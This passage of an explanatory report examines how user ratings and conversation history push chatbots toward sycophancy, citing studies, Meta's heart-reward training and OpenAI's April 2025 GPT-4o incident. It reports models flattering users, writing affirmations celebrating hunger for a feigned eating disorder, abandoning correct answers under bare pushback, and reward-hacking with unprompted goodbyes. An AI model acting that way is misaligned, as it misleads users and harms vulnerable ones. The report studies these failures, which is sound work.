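Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval but included no neutral version, because people often took attempts at a neutral reply as approval. The difference in ratings could therefore come from raters rewarding agreement, penalising criticism, or both.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their opinions with ordinary, objective, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic versions of an AI. They rated the objective version significantly lower for respect than the other three. It scored 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. But the ordinary version did not differ significantly from either sycophantic version in respect, satisfaction or trust.

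So people may rate objective answers lower without rating more flattering ones much higher. Another explanation is that the ordinary version was already quite agreeable, which would fit the high rates of endorsement in the 11 models above. In both cases, a developer using such ratings to improve an ordinary chatbot would gain little approval by making it more sycophantic but would lose approval by making it more objective. The sycophantic versions also did not keep people talking longer. Discussions averaged 3.28 exchanges with the strongly sycophantic version and 3.57 with the objective one.

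### Real thumbs on Claude

The studies so far asked people for ratings. *Who's in Charge?*, the analysis of Claude mentioned in the previous section, used ratings that people gave without being asked. It covers 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% got a thumbs-up.

Software classified these conversations by whether they could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm that a user's colleagues were conspiring against them, declare a partner "toxic", or write every message in a courtship. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall 79.8%. The paper gives these shares only in a chart, but they can be at most about 20 points higher, since no share can exceed 100%.

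Mrinank Sharma and the other researchers checked whether the pattern could arise because some topics attract both risky conversations and generous ratings. They found the same pattern in every topic area, so they reported only the combined results.

Timing is another possible explanation, because risky conversations became more common over the period and the share of thumbs-up also rose. The monthly share of thumbs-up was between 72.8% and 77.1% until January 2025 and between 81.2% and 83.7% from June 2025 onwards. If every risky conversation had taken place from June onwards, and users had rated them exactly like any other conversation in those months, their share of thumbs-up would have been about 83%, or 3 points above the overall figure. A comparison within each month would remove this effect.

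Even then, the correlation would not show that users gave a thumbs-up because of the risky advice. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The classification covered the conversation up to the rated message, so users may have been rating something else in the conversation. Risky conversations were also more common among users who were attached to Claude or dependent on it, who may press thumbs-up whatever it writes.

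The categories are also broader than sycophancy. In one of the paper's invented examples, a tired and hungry user with a deadline asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". The answer that counts as disempowering tells the user to eat something and then work for 45 minutes, and a thumbs-up for that could be entirely reasonable. The category of false beliefs is the closest to sycophancy, since Anthropic identifies sycophantic validation as the most common way in which Claude risks distorting beliefs. (In a separate test, a reward model of Anthropic's neither favoured nor penalised disempowering answers much overall.)

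The most informative results come from conversations in which the harm seemed to have actually happened. When users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below the overall figure. Many of these users expressed regret, for instance because a message Claude had drafted for them didn't sound like them. But when users had adopted false beliefs, the share was still above the overall figure. This is probably because people can see when a message has gone badly but usually don't realize that they have come to believe something false.

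### Users who notice and object

Many users notice flattery, and some put considerable effort into avoiding it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 keywords related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments written by 54,014 people in the second half of 2025.

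Some of these people devised their own tests. One proposed deliberately weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT approved of them. Others compared its answers with another chatbot's, or asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed to suit them. About 8% of the discussion was about instructions to make ChatGPT more critical. Other users learned to skip the compliments, switched to a competitor or stopped asking for personal advice.

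About 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy, and about 10% expressed positive ones. Several people credited ChatGPT's support with helping them through trauma, isolation or a mental health crisis. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing all sycophantic behaviour could be a mistake.

These percentages are weak evidence about users in general. The search selected people who were already discussing the subject, and the software judged their feelings by counting positive and negative words, so we can't conclude that users are evenly split. The posts do show that users could realistically give flattery a thumbs-down, and that some of those most bothered by it have left and no longer rate anything.

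Much of the irritation was about obvious praise, such as an opening line calling the user's question brilliant. Quiet agreement with a mistaken claim is much harder to notice, because someone has to know the subject already or test the chatbot with a deliberate mistake, as with the weak business ideas. Training on ratings may therefore make a chatbot drop the compliments but keep agreeing with mistaken claims.

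Batzner and colleagues raise the more basic objection that sycophancy researchers rarely ask people whether they perceive it. None of the studies they reviewed measured this. One had crowdworkers judge the model's overall performance instead. Batzner and colleagues recommend terms like "agreeableness bias" for research that measures only what the model does.

This is a fair criticism of tests that, for example, ask a model "Are you sure?" and count how often it changes its answer. It matters less for what ratings reward, because a thumbs-up counts the same whether the user noticed the flattery and enjoyed it or never noticed it. Whether users perceive sycophancy matters more for predicting which kinds they will rate down.

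*The Social Sycophancy Scale* has since measured perceived sycophancy directly. Its participants rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 99% of those for the highly sycophantic chatbots were above the average for the others. But in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the chatbot that took their side as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People seem to be good at recognising sycophancy when they are asked about it in a questionnaire, but much worse when the chatbot is taking their side in an argument.

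### Finding out before or after the rating

The user with the cold would have been much less pleased to be praised for taking amoxicillin if she had just read that it doesn't work against viruses. So whether users give more thumbs-up to agreement than to correction depends on how many mistaken users learn the truth before they rate the answer.

Suppose that agreeing with a mistaken user earns a thumbs-up 80% of the time if the user never learns the truth, and 10% of the time if the user learns it before rating. Correcting the user earns a thumbs-up 50% of the time. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements. If q is the share of mistaken users who find out in time, agreement earns a thumbs-up with probability

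0.8 · (1 − q) + 0.1 · q = 0.8 − 0.7q

Agreement and correction both get 50% thumbs-up when q, the share of users who find out in time, is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. Below that share, agreement gets more thumbs-up than correction. For example, agreement gets 66% when q is 20% and 38% when q is 60%, while correction gets 50% in both cases.

In general, the threshold is (a − c) / (a − b), where a is the thumbs-up rate for agreement among users who don't find out, b is the rate for agreement among those who do, and c is the rate for correction. The next table shows how the threshold changes when one assumption changes.

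| Change | Share of mistaken users who must find out in time |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| A better explanation raises the correction's thumbs-up from 50% to 65% | 21% |
| Agreement starts at 63%, as in the rough conversion from the live chats | 25% |
| Users who learn the truth give a correction a thumbs-up 80% of the time | 30% |
| Misled users who learn the truth are half as likely to leave a rating | 60% |
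| Misled users who learn the truth are twice as likely to leave a rating | 27% |

The last two rows matter because a user who discovers the error may be angry enough to press thumbs-down, or may close the chat without rating the answer. As with other missing ratings, the recorded ratings alone can't show which is more common.

The threshold helps identify where ratings are trustworthy. They should be most reliable when the user can test the answer immediately, as with a spreadsheet formula, or already knows the subject well. Even then, the user has to test the answer before rating it, and the rating won't reflect later failures, such as code that runs today but breaks next month.

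Ratings should be much less reliable for medical, legal and financial questions, where the consequences may take weeks or years to appear. Sometimes the consequences are also misleading. A cold goes away by itself, so a user who takes amoxicillin for one will probably feel better within days and may conclude that the drug worked and that the chatbot's wrong answer was right.

Advice about conflicts is probably the worst case. The user describes only one side, the other person isn't there to object, and the user may never learn who was right or, if they didn't apologize, what an apology might have achieved.

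Timing is especially difficult when a chatbot adapts within a session. The chatbot is supposed to use the rating in its next answer, so the user has perhaps a minute to find a mistake. That is long enough to judge tone or length, but often not long enough to check the facts.

Retraining leaves more time, but it pools many topics, which creates a different problem. Suppose that 80% of mistaken users find out in time when they ask about code, but only 5% do when they ask about relationships. With equal numbers of both, the average is 42.5%, so agreement and correction look almost equally popular overall. But a reward model can take the topic into account, so it could learn to favour correction for code and agreement for relationships. An overall comparison of thumbs, as in OpenAI's A/B tests, could miss this change.

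Pooling can also favour agreement when most mistaken users do find out, because most users are not mistaken. Suppose that 80% of users who state a view are right. Agreeing with them earns a thumbs-up 80% of the time and contradicting them earns one 20% of the time. For the mistaken 20%, let q be 60%, so that correction wins by 50% to 38%. A reward model that can't tell which users are mistaken sees only the averages:

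- **Agreeing:** 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 38% ≈ 72%
- **Contradicting:** 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 26%

The reward model would learn to favour agreement by a wide margin, even though the mistaken users preferred to be corrected. To avoid this, it needs another way to identify false claims.

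## Can a conversation by itself make a chatbot more agreeable?

A long conversation or a stored profile can make some chatbots more agreeable, even without user ratings. The evidence in this section comes from showing models different text without retraining them on it, so it is relevant to adaptation within a session and to stored profiles.

### Two weeks of real conversations

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, asking it whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 requests. The researchers then gave these conversations to five models and asked them for advice on ten new personal conflicts.

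They adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and ended each with a question like "Was I wrong?" GPT-4o counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. This is a cautious measure, since one mild criticism was enough for an answer not to count as sycophantic. GPT-4o's labels matched those of the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of answers.

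Each model answered in four conditions: with no earlier text, with unrelated machine-written conversations of the same length, with the student's own conversation, and with a short memory profile drawn from it. The table shows the share of sycophantic answers without earlier text and how many percentage points each kind of text added.

| Model | No earlier text | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversation | Memory profile |
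|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1 (not significant) | +2 (not significant) | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5 (not significant) | +3 (not significant) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6 (not significant) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

(The last two columns are regression estimates for students who were neither men nor liberal, but gender and politics made no significant difference.)

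The profile had by far the largest effect on three of the models. But it came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the raw conversation did not, so it is unclear how much of the effect was due to the profile itself. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Giving the models the same instruction with a stranger's profile would have helped separate the two.

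The unrelated conversations contained nothing about the student, yet they made three models more agreeable. In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. But the same kind of text made GPT-5.1 less agreeable and left Claude Sonnet 4 unchanged, so length doesn't have a consistent effect. The Llama results are less reliable because the model produced gibberish after many of the long conversations, and the researchers had to discard 55% of the unrelated conversations and 38% of the students' own.

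A second test measured whether models mirrored the students' political views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's conversation. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their views, from 1 to 4. The conversation alone made no significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.25 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini than when it inferred nothing.

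The study compares answers with and without a history, so it doesn't show agreement growing from one turn to the next. It didn't involve thumbs ratings either.

Earlier turns also improve many answers. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), an automated judge compared answers based on the whole conversation with answers based on only the user's last message. It rated the full-conversation answer more satisfying in 36% of cases and less satisfying in 6%. A chatbot that ignored the conversation to avoid sycophancy would usually be less useful.

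### An objection without a reason

If software adds a thumbs-down to the prompt, the model might read "the user disliked the last answer". Like a user's reply that says only "I don't think that's right", this message signals displeasure without giving a reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a correct answer under such pressure from correcting a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence.

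An objection only partly resembles a thumbs-down, because an objection claims that the answer is wrong, while a thumbs-down may only be about its tone. A thumbs-down can also be weak evidence of a real error, as it was for BlenderBot 3. It therefore makes sense to check the answer and keep it if it is correct.

Models don't reliably keep their answers when a user questions them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?"

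Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the objection from any information that came with it. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued the same conversations with different messages:

| Message after the first answer | Correct answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers fixed (of 81) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to answer again | 5 | 0 | 57% |
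| "Yes, that's correct", with the same request | 8 | 2 | 56.5% |
| An objection with no reason | 71 | 12 | 30% |
| An objection with the right answer | 15 | 65 | 84.5% |

The bare objection halved the model's accuracy, while the confirmation had almost no effect. If ratings in the prompt worked the same way, a thumbs-down would reduce accuracy much more than a thumbs-up.

An objection can also improve accuracy. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small models multiple-choice questions and replied to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied how much the models could write before giving a final answer, from 96 to 1,024 tokens.

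| Model and length of reply | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, long | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, short | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, long | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

With room to reason, the models fixed many more mistakes and lost correct answers about as often or slightly more often. The net effect depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a is that share, k is the share of correct answers lost and c is the share of wrong answers fixed, the change in accuracy is

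(1 − a) · c − a · k

This is positive when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the threshold is 0.432 / 0.568, or about 76%.

For a thumbs-down, a should be the share of correct answers among the answers users *dislike*. If half of the disliked answers are right and the model responds as Qwen3-4B did, accuracy on those answers would rise from 50% to about 65%. But if 90% are right, as might happen when people ask about antibiotics for a cold, accuracy would fall to about 82%. With Tran's figures, the threshold is only 20%, so a bare objection would nearly always do harm.

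The gap between 76% and 20% is probably related to the tasks. Tran asked for brief answers to trivia questions, and a model that can't recall a fact may have little to reason about. Lee offered four options and space to reconsider them. Both studies used small models, so neither figure is a good estimate for today's leading chatbots.

### Several objections in a row

Models differ widely in how often they give up correct answers under pushback. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested questions that each model had answered correctly even when the options were swapped. Pushback without any content led Gemma-2-9B to give up 0.8% of its correct answers, Mistral-7B 10.7% and Llama-3.1-8B 38.6%. When the user stated a wrong opinion instead, several rounds had more effect on all three models than one round.

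In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), models that started with a correct answer changed it about 10% of the time throughout the conversation. For models that started with a wrong answer, the rate reached 50% by the fourth turn. That is mildly reassuring, although some of these models may have switched to another wrong answer.

Reasoning at length doesn't fully protect a model from giving in to pushback. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put reasoning models through eight turns of pushback. The most common failure among the strong models was to reason correctly to the end and then state the wrong answer. A user who reads only the final answer wouldn't know that the model had worked out the right one.

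Real users rarely repeat the same objection eight times. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, used another language model to play users who, over five messages, insist, appeal to their experience or describe their distress. An automated judge gave separate scores for giving way and for showing understanding of the user's feelings. Under sustained pressure, the eight models tended to give way, or to become cold and dismissive when told to prioritise accuracy. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

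### Changing only the verdict

The most direct way to test the effect of a thumbs-down would be to show a model the same conversation with different ratings and compare its accuracy. Two experiments come close to this, but their results conflict.

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict the products of chemical reactions. After each prediction, they sent the model a verdict that did not depend on whether the prediction was right. The table compares the effect of these verdicts on the fully trained model with that of a neutral request to review the answer, after which the model's accuracy was 41.1%.

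| Verdict | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | Gain of less than 1 point |
| There may be an issue with the answer | −2.1 points |
| An evaluator marked the answer as incorrect | −8.7 points |
| The answer is incorrect | −9.2 points |

Across training stages, the model gave up 22–32% of its correct answers when told they were wrong, compared with 3–6% after the neutral request. It fixed only about 6% of its wrong answers.

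The messages differed mainly in their verdict, but the two harshest also told the model to give the correct product, while the neutral one let it keep its answer. Some of the loss may therefore come from following an instruction to change. The mild message only asked the model to double-check, which is probably closer to a thumbs-down, and its effect was much smaller.

The loss from being told "incorrect" more than doubled in the last stage of training, from 4.1 to 9.2 points. That stage rewarded answers that matched the recorded product and used no human ratings, so training on people's approval can't be the only cause of this kind of sycophancy.

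*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker effects when the verdict was a number. It re-examined *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), which had shown that a frozen model's answers improve as its earlier attempts and their scores accumulate in the prompt. Kwon and colleagues kept the attempts but reversed, randomized or removed the scores. On programming problems and tasks in a simulated science lab, the model improved almost as much as it had with the true scores.

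In another test, six models worked on programming problems with five fixed attempts in the prompt. True scores helped more than both random and reversed scores in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. Including the attempts had more effect than including their scores. For example, one model repeated its worst attempt 0.7% of the time when that attempt wasn't in the prompt, 3.1% when it was, and 2.5% when the prompt also included its low score. A disliked answer that stays in the prompt may therefore be slightly more likely to be repeated.

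Wording may explain the difference. Aneesh and colleagues addressed the model directly and asked for a response, while Kwon and colleagues attached numbers to a list of past attempts. If so, a thumbs-down could have almost no effect or be quite disruptive, depending on how the developer's software phrases it.

Neither experiment used verdicts based on a user's taste, and neither measured whether a verdict on one answer affected answers to other questions. No published experiment seems to vary only a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down and then measure accuracy, so the evidence that ratings within a session make a chatbot less accurate is indirect.

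A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly add a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or nothing after both correct and incorrect answers, then check the revised answer and the answers to the next few questions.

### How a loop could form

Ratings could make the problem worse if users approved of each softer answer and their approval made later answers softer still. Suppose the chatbot can switch between a neutral and a warm style, and the user with the cold rates its answers.

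| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The chatbot correctly explains that amoxicillin won't help, and she presses thumbs-down. | Measured in part. People rate criticism lower than agreement, and BlenderBot 3's users gave many good messages a thumbs-down. |
| The software notes her dislike in the prompt or switches to the warm style. | Assumed. The companies don't say that they use thumbs this way. |
| The next answer is softer and plays down the correction. | Inferred from experiments with objections and verdicts. |
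| She presses thumbs-up. | Inferred from ratings on questionnaires, which favoured agreement. |
| The software now favours the warm style. | Follows from the calculation below, if a bandit chooses the style. |
| Later answers on other subjects are less accurate. | Inferred. The effect of memory profiles on unrelated advice comes closest. |

With Thompson sampling, the method described earlier, two ratings are enough to make the software strongly favor one style. One thumbs-down gives the neutral style the curve Beta(1,2), and one thumbs-up gives the warm style Beta(2,1). The software would then choose the warm style five times in six. Another thumbs-up for the warm style would raise that to nine times in ten. The neutral style would get fewer and fewer chances to receive better ratings.

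The third step is the least certain, because a softer answer can be just as accurate. In Lee's experiment, one model, OLMo-2-7B, opened about 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but gave up only about 20% of its correct answers. If the chatbot apologised for sounding harsh but still explained about viruses, the loop would soften its tone without making its answers less accurate.

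Users also usually rate too few answers in a session for the loop to start, because it needs at least two ratings, and they have to be on the right answers.

A stored profile removes that limit because it can collect ratings over many sessions. Jain and colleagues found the largest increases in agreement when the chatbot had such a profile, and OpenAI has said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

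## What happened when companies trained on users' reactions?

Meta, OpenAI and the code-editor company Cursor have each retrained a live product on its users' pooled reactions and published some of the results. None of the three cases is about adaptation within a session.

The companies trained on different reactions:

| Product | Reaction | When it comes | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | A heart | Just after reading | The answer moved or pleased the user |
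| ChatGPT | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Just after reading | The user approved or disapproved |
| Composer, Cursor's programming model | Keeping or removing the code, and complaining in the next message | Usually within an hour | The user could work with the result |

Only Cursor's signals are implicit feedback.

### Predicting hearts at Meta

Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues checked whether hearts were related to long-term satisfaction. They compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active in the second week. When the share of answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

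If half of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds means that about 52% do. That difference is small for a large change in behaviour, since users put hearts on only about one message in a thousand. It is also only a correlation, and may arise because enthusiastic people both give more hearts and come back more often.

Given one answer with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. It also predicted how users would react to whole versions of the chatbot. Han and colleagues took ten versions that they had not trained on hearts and computed each version's average predicted score on the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version went through a live A/B test. The researchers suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside separate checks of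 helpfulness, factuality and safety.

But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it would probably only help with tone and style. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering such examples out of the training data hardly helped, so the researchers kept them and relied on a separate safety reward.

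Unlike an annotator's choice, a heart doesn't compare two answers. Han and colleagues tested whether this makes a reward model less accurate, using a public Anthropic dataset of annotators' comparisons. They randomly discarded one answer from each pair and labelled the other as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on pairs, and the gap shrank as the amount of data grew. The format of the rating is therefore probably not the main obstacle. But the annotators judged answers they were assigned, so the test didn't cover the effects of users' moods or their choice of what to rate.

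### More hearts, less help

Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. During training, the model wrote four answers to a prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the update made similar answers more likely. All three versions used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight on hearts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
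|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts, predicted | – | +18% | +33% |
| Change in hearts, live | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

(The predicted changes follow from the reward model's average scores for the three versions.)

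The live results come from an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. The gains are small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million answers to 1,097 with one version and 1,280 with another. The 28% increase is solid, but the 9.7% increase is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although some users give many hearts and most give none. If this clustering raised the variance by just 17%, the smaller increase would no longer be statistically significant. The larger increase would remain significant even if the variance were almost nine times as high.

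Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the reward score's zero point is arbitrary, but the Bradley–Terry formula can convert the gaps in score into preference rates. It predicts that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, based on a gap of 0.07 points, and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, based on a gap of 0.25 points. The aggressive version was therefore noticeably but not dramatically less helpful. This assumes that the helpfulness reward model predicts annotators' preferences well, since no annotators compared these versions directly.

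Both versions trained on hearts gave more unsafe answers in the safety test. They also refused harmless requests slightly less often, as one would expect if the hearts reward penalised refusals. None of the published figures shows whether the answers became more or less accurate.

### "Bye! Sending Love!"

The clearest change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where users had already given the most hearts.

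The training also produced a reward hack. Users often gave a heart to a friendly goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

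The goodbyes account for only a small part of the gain. The share of messages with "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points in the aggressive version. If each of these extra messages was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would have raised total hearts by about 2%, while the actual increase was 28%. Most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone.

Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes in the moderate version and classified it as free of visible reward hacking. That classification is generous, because the share of the version's messages containing "bye" had already nearly tripled, and it answered one user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

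The training setup may have made the hack easier. Each reward model scored only answers to its own set of prompts, so when the model answered gibberish with a goodbye, the hearts reward could score that answer highly without the helpfulness reward scoring it at all. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. They did not test this, but found that trying different weights worked reasonably well.

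### A thumbs reward in ChatGPT

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o caused more serious problems, in a product that 500 million people used every week. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

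A new reward can weaken an old one without altering it. Suppose the primary signal gives 0.8 to an answer that corrects the user and 0.6 to one that agrees, while the thumbs reward gives 0.5 to the correction and 0.8 to the agreement. If the thumbs reward makes up a share s of the total weight, the two answers score

correction = 0.8 · (1 − s) + 0.5 · s = 0.8 − 0.3s

agreement = 0.6 · (1 − s) + 0.8 · s = 0.6 + 0.2s

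Training favours the correction as long as s is below 40%. Above that, it favours agreement, even though the primary signal still scores the correction higher by the same margin. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

It is unclear how much of GPT‑4o's sycophancy the thumbs ratings caused. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change had looked beneficial individually. It has not published the obvious test, a comparison with the same update minus the thumbs reward. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* more definitely attributes the sycophancy to training on the thumbs buttons.

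The new reward can't explain all of GPT‑4o's sycophancy, because the model stayed unusually sycophantic after OpenAI removed the update. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that GPT‑4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Earlier training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed, since OpenAI describes such ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models. Annotators' preferences may have contributed too, because annotators also tend to favour answers that match the user's views.

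### Five days in April

The update was live for only a few days.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Started the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and changed its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day |
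| Tuesday 29 April | Published a first statement |
| Friday 2 May | Published a longer account of what had gone wrong |

OpenAI writes that, besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

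OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o for some time and was researching related problems, but its release process included no test for it. OpenAI released the update based on the automated and A/B test results despite the expert testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

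The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it used thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that training had just started to reward. If training raises the share of thumbs-up, an A/B test should show more of them whether the answers are better or just more flattering. A thumbs-up from the user with the cold, for praising her decision to take amoxicillin, could have rewarded agreement during training and then counted in favour of releasing the model. The test also included side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, but those too measure what people like. The only evidence against release was the testers' impressions.

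Meta's A/B test has the same limitation. It shows convincingly that training on heart reactions produces more of them, but the evidence of a problem came from other measures and from reading the answers.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. It said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations, but did not promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

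In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user comes back, can be much harder to predict from individual answers. A company that measured long-term satisfaction by return visits could also end up rewarding sycophancy again, because people in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues said they would be more likely to return to the chatbot that took their side.

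For its next major model, GPT‑5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones and used the scores as a reward in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, GPT‑4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT‑5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT‑4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

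These are large reductions, and the live figures are better evidence than the test set because they come from a random sample of real answers. But the card doesn't report how common sycophancy was to begin with, so readers can't work out how much remained. It also doesn't define what counted as sycophantic. If the tests were scored in a similar way to the training, the results may overstate the improvement, just as thumbs ratings can overstate the quality of a model trained on them.

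### Sycophancy in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI publishes safety reports, called system cards, with its models. The 2026 cards for its everyday chat models don't continue the earlier series of sycophancy scores. The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers disallowed content, images and mental health, but not sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), on the August update to ChatGPT, has no section on sycophancy. The safety, health, hallucination and alignment sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give no score for it.

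OpenAI could still be running the sycophancy tests it promised without publishing them. Some may belong to a set of tests that *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents for checking whether models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour. The rules cover honesty, factuality and personality, and discourage sycophancy. But outsiders can no longer use the system cards to see whether each new chat model is more or less sycophantic than the last.

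The cards do report on related harms. In one test, a language model plays a distressed or dependent user in a long conversation, and a grader checks every answer. OpenAI found that 96.1% of answers from GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the August models, were acceptable in conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. For self-harm, the rate fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, the only statistically significant decline. Experiments with real users showed no increase in bad answers on either subject, and OpenAI said it was investigating the difference. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so they don't show how common bad answers are in ordinary use.

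The user with the cold is neither in crisis nor dependent on the chatbot, so it could do well on these tests and still tell her that taking amoxicillin was sensible. The tests of factual accuracy are more relevant to her. One uses conversations in which users flagged an error in an earlier model's answer. For GPT‑5.6, an automated grader with web access checked the new model's claims. OpenAI also measured whether GPT‑6 Astra repeated the error the user had flagged.

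This seems a safer use of complaints than turning them into rewards. If a user wrongly flags a correct answer, a grader that checks the facts can still mark the new answer as right. But these conversations contain only mistakes that somebody noticed. They leave out false answers that pleased the user, which training on ratings is most likely to encourage.

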